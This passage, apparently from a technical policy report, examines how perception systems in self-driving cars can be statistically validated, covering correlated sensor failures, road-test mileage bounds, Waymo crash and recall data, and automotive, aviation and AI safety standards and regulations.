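deaths per hour = encounters per hour × p × deaths per miss

With one critical encounter every 100 hours, a detector at our limit of 1 miss in 10,000, and one death for every ten misses, we would expect 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ without help from another sensor, the miss probability p would have to be 1 in a million. All three factors are estimates. If each comes with a 95% upper bound, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence that all three hold. Zhao notes that most robustness estimators provide a confidence measure, but that it is harder to carry the uncertainty through to the claim about the system.

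### Two sensors that fail together

A manufacturer can add a radar instead of making the camera system a hundred times better, and have the car brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian. If each sensor misses 1 encounter in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the pedestrian in 1 encounter in a million.

Now suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, and each misses about 0.05% the rest of the time. Each still misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. But both miss together in 0.25% of the heavy-rain encounters, which adds 25 joint misses per million encounters overall, while all other weather adds about 0.25. The pair fails about 25 times as often as multiplying the overall miss rates would predict, even though the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

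Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee derived the general rule in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If θ is the probability of failure under given conditions, and is the same for both channels, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than independence predicts. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the rule to channels built by different methods, replacing the variance with the covariance of the two failure probabilities. The covariance can be negative if each channel does well where the other does badly. This possibility is the best argument for pairing a camera with a radar, since darkness hampers only the camera. But heavy rain can hamper both, and a parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car.

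John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs for the same task, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Eight failed together on two of those inputs. Neural networks may also fail together. A camera network and a lidar network that learn from the same annotators' labels will both learn from labels that omit the pedestrians those annotators overlooked.

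The supplier Mobileye has made the best-known case for separate sensing channels. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), its researchers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua accept that nobody can drive enough hours to validate a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly. They propose to validate the subsystems one at a time. Let each of three subsystems fail with probability q in an hour, and let any two fail together at most c times as often as independence implies. A majority vote then fails with a probability of at most

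3 × c × q²

With q = 10⁻⁵ and c = 3, this is just under 10⁻⁹. Each subsystem needs about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, compared with 3 billion for the whole system. The formula treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, which is cautious if failures last a second. They expect c to be small because the sensors make different errors. Fog, for example, makes a camera miss objects but makes a lidar detect objects that aren't there.

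Nobody has measured c. In the rain example it was 25. If it were 1,000, the vote would fail 300 times as often as the target allows, and testing each subsystem separately would give the same results. To confirm that c is at most 3, testers would have to show that any two subsystems fail together no more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, which would take 10 billion hours without a joint failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA raised this objection to redundant software in 1993, arguing that engineers can't assume independence and that checking it takes as long as testing the complete system. Engineers have good reason to expect separate subsystems to make a car safer, but they can't establish how safe it is by multiplying the subsystems' failure rates.

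Elon Musk objects to extra sensors for a different reason. He argued in 2025 that radar and lidar make a car less safe because the software has to choose between sensors when they disagree. His argument has some merit, since a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle will have nearly all the false alarms of both. But that problem comes from how the software combines the sensor data, and removing the radar leaves the car without a way to detect what the camera misses.

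### Miles without a death

The obvious alternative is to test the complete car on the road, where every dependence between its parts is already present. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how much driving this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a 95% upper bound at that level requires

ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

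without a death. A hundred cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. That is the most favourable case. If the car really is 20% safer than human drivers, it needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all, which would take the same hundred cars 500 years. For police-reported crashes, at 190 per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough.

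A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is even harder to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a billion hours is more than 100,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 10,000 cars running continuously would need 34 years to collect the required 3 billion failure-free hours, and the software could not change during that time.

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

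t / (t + s)

If we start out knowing almost nothing about a system's reliability, a year without failure gives it an even chance of getting through the next year. For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 hours, it must first run for 99,000 hours without failing. Anyone who believes in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of realistic length must therefore have been nearly convinced before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence for such a belief, including good development practice and experience with similar systems, and found none of it strong enough.

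### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car drives its first public mile, engineers know something about it from simulations, design reviews and tests of its parts. The usual Bayesian calculation requires them to express this knowledge as a complete probability distribution, and parts of the distribution they never thought about can determine the result. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to avoid this problem. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

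Take RAND's limit, L = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before the road test, the engineers have confidence θ that the car meets a design goal G ten times lower. In the worst case, all of θ sits exactly at G and the rest lies just above L. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θe^(−Gn) / (θe^(−Gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Ln))

These are the distances that raise it to 95%:

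| Confidence in the design goal before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

With 90% prior confidence, the road test is less than a third as long as RAND's. With 50%, it is slightly longer than RAND's, so weak prior evidence doesn't shorten the test. The method also doesn't make a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour practical to demonstrate. Even with 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, the fleet would need to drive 830 million hours without a failure.

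The result now depends on whether the evidence justifies θ. If the engineers claim 90% when their evidence justifies only 50%, their 76 million miles support a confidence of 68%, not the 95% they report. A manufacturer has a strong incentive to set θ too high, and this much road data won't reveal the error.

A single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero in the limit, because the least favourable distribution then puts all of θ on a failure rate of zero, which the death rules out. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the source of the earlier example with 43 deaths, therefore has the engineers also state the lowest failure rate they consider possible.

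### What 50 million driverless miles show

Waymo has now driven enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to December 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. The third column of the table gives the number of crashes expected at human crash rates over Waymo's mileage.

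| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
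| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The overall reduction of 68% depends on what counts as a crash. Waymo had to report almost any contact, while people often don't call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted only the 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes that met this test. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06.

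The researchers' judgement was fairly reliable. Police were involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers had classed as too minor to report. Adding 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes back into the count would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

The sample is too small to draw conclusions about deaths or pedestrian crashes. An average human driver would also get through 50 million of these miles without a fatal crash 33% of the time, and would have at most one pedestrian crash 8% of the time. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. The study also leaves out freeways, where Waymo didn't yet drive without a human, and every other company, because only Waymo published its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey therefore describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless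 cars crash less often than people* (2026).

These figures also do not give a failure rate for the perception system. A crash rate depends on the whole car, including its maps, planning software and remote human assistants. It also depends on whether other people get out of the way.

### Perception failures and planning failures

Recall filings are more informative about causes. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Perception had worked but the car responded wrongly, so a better detector would not have changed the outcome. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

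Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is a subtler case. The company's cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The sensors still worked, and a perception test could have given identical scores before and after the release, because the fault came from a new prediction method feeding an old planning rule.

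Waymo reported "successful validation" of the fix in its filing, and the fix reached all affected cars by 17 November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations under review had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. None of the incidents in the original recall involved a collision, so counting crashes would not have revealed the defect, a limitation that Streetsblog also points out.

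In the construction-zone recall, perception and planning both failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen events. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing attributes those seven events to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the filing estimates that 100% of them were affected.

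Twelve of the thirteen events happened on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. These are the simultaneous failures of identical software that Koopman and Widen warn about, and calculations based on road-test mileage don't account for them. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without a failure and still provide little evidence of how it will handle the next unusual closure.

Waymo updated the software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls that month. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a remedy.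 The other recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a traffic officer who was then briefly hidden from view. It is hard to say whether the tracker or the planner was at fault, because a tracker has to keep a record of a person who is hidden from view and a planner has to determine how long an instruction remains valid.

The clearest case implicating perception is still under investigation and involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. The inquiry began in 2024, after a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the summary of its preliminary evaluation, NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and describes the problem as FSD failing to detect that poor visibility had degraded its view and failing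 to warn the driver. The regulator has since raised the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall.

The human driver is the backup in this design, and the warning is supposed to get the driver to take over when the cameras can't see well enough. If the software judges visibility from the same camera images that the detector uses, glare can make both the detector and the warning fail, which makes it a common cause like the heavy rain in the earlier example. NHTSA's information request to Tesla describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common driving conditions. A test of the detector in glare would therefore have to record both each missed pedestrian and whether the driver got a warning in time to brake.

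## What standards and regulators ask for

Most rules for perception systems set no failure limit, confidence level or sampling method, so a manufacturer will find few official figures to replace the running example's acceptance limit of 1 missed encounter in 10,000. The manufacturer instead chooses its own criteria and argues in writing that the system meets them. This argument can include evidence that test scores leave out, but it can also rely on an estimate without a bound or an operating domain that excludes the hard cases.

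### Industry standards for cars

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the safety standards that most carmakers follow. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it, and the manufacturer either checks its own compliance or hires an assessor.

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken circuit or a programming error. It limits random hardware failures in the most critical functions to fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, but sets no failure rate for software. A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun often has no such fault, because every part works as designed.

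ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously. The manufacturer looks for these conditions, improves the system, and then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions nobody has thought of. To do this, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and uses it to work out how long to test. The annexes explain the statistics, but the manufacturer chooses both the limit and the confidence level.

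Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 60% cuts the number of encounters the pedestrian detector must complete without a miss from 29,956 to 9,163. A detector exactly at the limit passes the shorter test 40% of the time, and one that misses twice as often passes it 16% of the time. If the manufacturer reports only that it validated the detector to 1 in 10,000, a reader can't tell which test it ran.

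ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a blog post by a safety engineer, describes the main additions. The manufacturer has to define the operating domain and enforce its limits while the car is running, document where the training data came from, and show that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. A manufacturer that recorded its test scenes in summer could believe they are representative, although the detector in the running example meets its limit in summer and exceeds it in winter.

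### The UN and EU rules for automated cars

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The treaty notification (United Nations, 2026) gives the contracting parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

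The regulation requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It prescribes no fixed test procedures, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the parallel text for countries outside the UN approval system has no single performance figure either. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts deliberately rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

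The car has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer decides how to apply this comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that the manufacturer should explain its choice, but the guidance doesn't rank one approach above another. If the manufacturer compares its car with a simulated driver who takes half a second longer to react than an alert person, that driver travels seven metres further at 50 km/h before braking. Some collisions that an alert person would have avoided then look unavoidable, and the car appears safer than it is. A national approval authority, or a testing organisation that it appoints, has to notice this when it assesses the safety case.

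The United States and China take part through the parallel global technical regulation, which has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country starts its own national process and may decline to adopt the text, as NHTSA (2026) notes in its request for comments. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The EU has binding rules for certain driverless vehicles, including shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* forbids "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service within the same operating domain. The manufacturer submits the operating domain, the acceptance criteria and its selection of test scenarios, and a national approval authority assesses them.

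A footnote in the technical annex to these rules suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, while allowing other measures. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which it can't collect before it has approval to run a fleet. It would have to estimate the death rate from the performance of the car's parts instead. On the previous section's figures, a pedestrian detector with 1 miss in 10,000 would account for the entire 10⁻⁷ by itself.

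The definition also combines the risks to occupants and other road users. A car could therefore meet it while being more dangerous to pedestrians than a human driver, as long as it protected its occupants better.

### Britain's preference for behaviours

The British government has explained in detail why it doesn't want a numerical target. *Automated vehicles*, a consultation the Department for Transport published in June 2026, contains a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which the transport secretary would use to decide whether a car may drive itself. Like the UN regulation, the draft uses a careful and competent human driver as the standard. It lists ten behavioural principles, such as detecting hazards early and adapting to the weather.

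Respondents to an earlier consultation had suggested numerical standards, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives three main reasons against them. Early fleets will be too small to support statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to choose, because safety varies between types of road and local collision records are not always reliable. Collisions are also counted only after they happen, so the transport secretary would not know the result when deciding whether to authorise the car.

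Two of the principles guard against overestimating a car's safety. Comparisons with human drivers should use data from similar places and from people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a manufacturer can't make its car look safer by including drunk drivers. The car should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, a protection missing from the EU definition of unreasonable risk.

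The weak point is how to test behaviour. The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Driving examiners make a similar inference about people, and it usually works because someone who notices twenty pedestrians will notice nearly all of them. A neural network can recognise a hundred pedestrians and still miss the next one for no reason obvious to a person. If a detector misses no pedestrians in 100 encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3%, which is 300 times the limit in the running example. A detector with a miss rate ten times the limit would pass that test 90% of the time.

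The principles are still a draft, and Parliament has yet to approve the final text. In October 2026 the industry association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department was about to analyse the responses. techUK supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets but wants more guidance on how to apply the principles. It also asks the department to apply them flexibly, which could leave the assessor even more to decide.

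### American plans for repeatable tests

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA checks vehicles on the market and can act against dangerous defects, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale, and none of the federal standards yet specifies how well an automated car must perceive its surroundings.

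NHTSA plans to change this. Its July 2026 agenda includes a project to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and to measure each one with objective, practicable and repeatable tests (Sidley, *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He told Bloomberg that the agency aims to finish before President Trump's term ends (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). Sidley doubts it will, because NHTSA had not yet proposed a rule and planned only to ask for comments first.

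The existing federal standard for automatic emergency braking shows what such tests could look like. The car must brake for a pedestrian dummy on a test track without touching it, at set speeds and in set conditions. A test like this is hard to dispute, and any laboratory can repeat it. But it shows only that the car succeeded in those conditions, which the manufacturer knew in advance and could tune the software for. Even without tuning, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians would pass ten such runs 60% of the time. Morrison's certainty would cover only compliance with the standard, and the failure rate on the road could still be far too high.

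### Aviation's number and EASA's bounds

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. The certification rules for large aeroplanes require that a failure that would cause a catastrophe be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Levy and Perl present this as the model for AI regulation. But the figure applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, including their backups, and engineers calculate it largely from hardware failure rates. For software, the industry standard DO-178C defines levels based on how serious the consequences of an error could be, and sets stricter development tasks for the more serious levels. Completing those tasks doesn't establish a failure rate, and engineers may not use the software's level as a failure rate in the safety calculation.

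The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further for machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning applications, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. It expects applicants to provide generalisation bounds as numbers. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error rate on the data used to develop it and its error rate in operation, and a bound limits this gap at a chosen confidence level 1 − δ. A classical version, for a network that training selects from |H| possible networks using n independent images, is

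true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The term ln|H| is necessary because training selects the network that fits these particular images, which has the same effect as submitting the best of twenty versions. This term is enormous for deep networks. Even a small one with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With a million training images, the square root comes to 3.3, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below 330%. Much tighter bounds exist for some networks, but they are usually still far too loose to support a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

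A separate test set solves this problem because its images played no part in selecting the network. |H| is then 1, and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality, though the exact binomial bound is tighter. Both bounds require images drawn independently from the distribution in operation. The applicant chooses δ and describes the operating domain, so EASA has to check whether the description omits conditions the aircraft will meet.

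The concept paper is guidance without legal force. In November 2025 EASA published a formal rule proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. This proposal is meant to set the general requirements, and a second is meant to add rules for particular areas of aviation.

The European and American standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a technical standard to go with such rules, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. It sets out a development process, from data collection to installation in the aircraft, for networks whose training ends before they enter service. The aviation authority would check that the applicant had followed the process. A company can follow it conscientiously and still not know its detector's failure rate, so the process can't replace a bound on that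 rate.

### Safety functions in machines

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, does set numbers. Many standards for factory machinery and chemical plants build on it. Each safety function has to reach one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Failure probability per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
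| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies only if the function has to act no more than once a year. Using it for a function that has to act more often overstates safety. The pedestrian detector illustrates this, although cars have their own standard. One miss in 10,000 encounters would be SIL 3 in the middle column. But with a critical encounter every 100 hours, the detector has to act several times a year in normal use, so the right-hand column applies. Its rate is then 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is only SIL 1.

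The numbers in the table are also mainly useful for hardware, because engineers can estimate its failure rate by adding up those of its components. For software, the standard prescribes development techniques, though an annex gives the number of failure-free operations needed for each level at 95% and 99% confidence, provided that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. Assessors check compliance, and they must be more independent of the manufacturer at the higher levels.

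The current edition dates from 2010, before deep networks became common. The ISO/IEC 22440 series will cover AI in safety functions but is still in development, according to a 2026 press release from the German testing company TÜV SÜD.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any sector. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to prove a stated property, such as that a label stays the same under limited changes in brightness. A third, on statistical methods, is planned. The published parts don't specify how large the disturbances must be or what share of images must withstand them. A manufacturer could therefore follow the second part correctly, prove robustness to brightness changes of one step, and describe its detector as formally verified under an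 international standard. A customer who didn't ask about the size of the disturbances would learn almost nothing about robustness to fog or glare.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This is more precise than most rules for automated cars, but the provider still chooses the thresholds, and the Act sets no confidence level.

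A provider can declare a benchmark score without a confidence bound. If a classifier makes one mistake on 1,000 test images, the provider can state an accuracy of 99.9% in the instructions. But the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the classifier's error rate is 0.47%, almost five times the 0.1% that the declared score implies.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Act requires the EU to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Where Article 15 does apply, an amending law has delayed its obligations. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

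One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them, including one on accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. If the final standard accepts a score without a bound, authorities will presume this even for systems whose failure rate is uncertain. For many of the listed uses, the provider assesses conformity itself, while products may need an outside assessor called a notified body.

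### TÜV SÜD and QuantPi

These assessments have begun to include statistical evidence, although the law sets no limit to compare it with. In 2026 TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, a German company whose software tests AI systems and reports results with confidence limits. According to the press release, a notified body for machinery has formally recognised QuantPi's evidence. The companies plan to start with robots and other machines that work near people. The EU's new Machinery Regulation increases the demands on safety evidence for these machines from January 2027.

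A confidence interval improves on a plain benchmark score because it shows how little a short test can prove. But the announcement gives no failure limit, confidence level or rule for choosing the test scenes, so readers can't tell what result a machine would need to pass. QuantPi also advertises that its method requires no access to the training data. That makes it easier to test a supplier's sealed system, but the tester then can't check whether the test images were used in training. If they were, the interval is centred on a result that is too good. Testing on recordings the manufacturer has never seen would prevent this.

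The following table compares the rules on the points that matter for a robustness estimate.

| Rule | Failure limit | Confidence level and sampling | Who checks | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | manufacturer chooses | manufacturer chooses | manufacturer or hired assessor | published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | manufacturer chooses | manufacturer chooses | manufacturer or hired assessor | preliminary, since 2024 |
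| UN Regulation No. 185 | none | manufacturer justifies its choice | national approval authority | adopted by the forum, open to objections |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative only | manufacturer proposes | national approval authority | in force, amended 2026 |
| British safety principles | none | none | transport secretary | draft |
| US performance standards | not yet known | repeatable tests planned | manufacturer, then NHTSA | no proposal yet |
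| EASA guidance on machine learning | none for the network | bound required, applicant chooses the level | EASA | guidance, with a rule proposal from 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | none for the network | process requirements | aviation authority | draft as of November 2025 |
| IEC 61508 | yes, by SIL | 95% or 99% in an annex on software | assessor | 2010 edition |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | none | user chooses | whoever relies on the result | two parts published |
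| ISO/IEC 22440 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | in development |
| AI Act, Article 15 | none | provider chooses | provider or notified body | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### The dispute over numerical limits

Levy and Perl argue that a risk-based law is incomplete if it never defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Under current rules, a manufacturer often both sets the limit on tolerable risk and measures whether its system meets it. They propose that an authority publish the limit in advance, which would prevent the manufacturer from adjusting it to fit the result. A regulator also needs a limit to control false acceptances, since it can't calculate how often unsafe systems will pass until it has defined "unsafe".

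The strongest argument against a numerical limit is the British one about data, and it applies even to the pedestrian detector. With one critical encounter every 100 hours, a car would need about 3 million hours of ordinary driving to meet 29,956 of them. Waymo's 50 million driverless miles amount to about 2 million hours at 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer would have to stage or simulate most of the encounters and then argue that they resemble real streets, so it would still need a qualitative argument even with a numerical limit.

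A number also covers only the failures someone decided to count. A miss rate for pedestrians would not have revealed that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. An assessor could have objected under a general principle, such as safe interaction with vulnerable road users, even if nobody had foreseen this fault. If approval depended on one figure, manufacturers would have a reason to improve it even if the system got worse in other ways. For example, a detector can avoid misses by raising constant false alarms.

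But the shortage of data is a problem for qualitative standards too. A manufacturer with too little evidence to show that its car meets a numerical limit also has too little to show that the car is as safe as a careful human driver. Regulators can overlook this uncertainty in a written argument, but an upper bound makes it explicit. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, for example, the bound is still 10 in 10,000, so the regulator can see that the evidence falls short by a factor of ten.

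The two approaches can work together, because a safety case may contain any kind of evidence. A regulator could require a bound for every claim about how often something fails, set limits for the failures that testers can count, and judge the rest of the case on its arguments. Setting a limit such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a perception system before anyone can credibly test whether the system meets it would be a mistake, because it would push manufacturers toward extrapolated figures they can't check.

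Officials are still negotiating how the UN rules should develop. The European Commission's proposals of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include objective, measurable criteria for classifying incidents, early-warning indicators of safety problems, and an emergency plan for fleet-wide failures. A Dutch proposal from the same month, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would instead regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes over a system's lifetime, with no test procedures for particular AI products and no new approval for each model update. A manufacturer could then repair a dangerous detector quickly, but it could also replace a detector that had passed 29,956 encounters with an untested, retrained one, unless its own processes required a new test.
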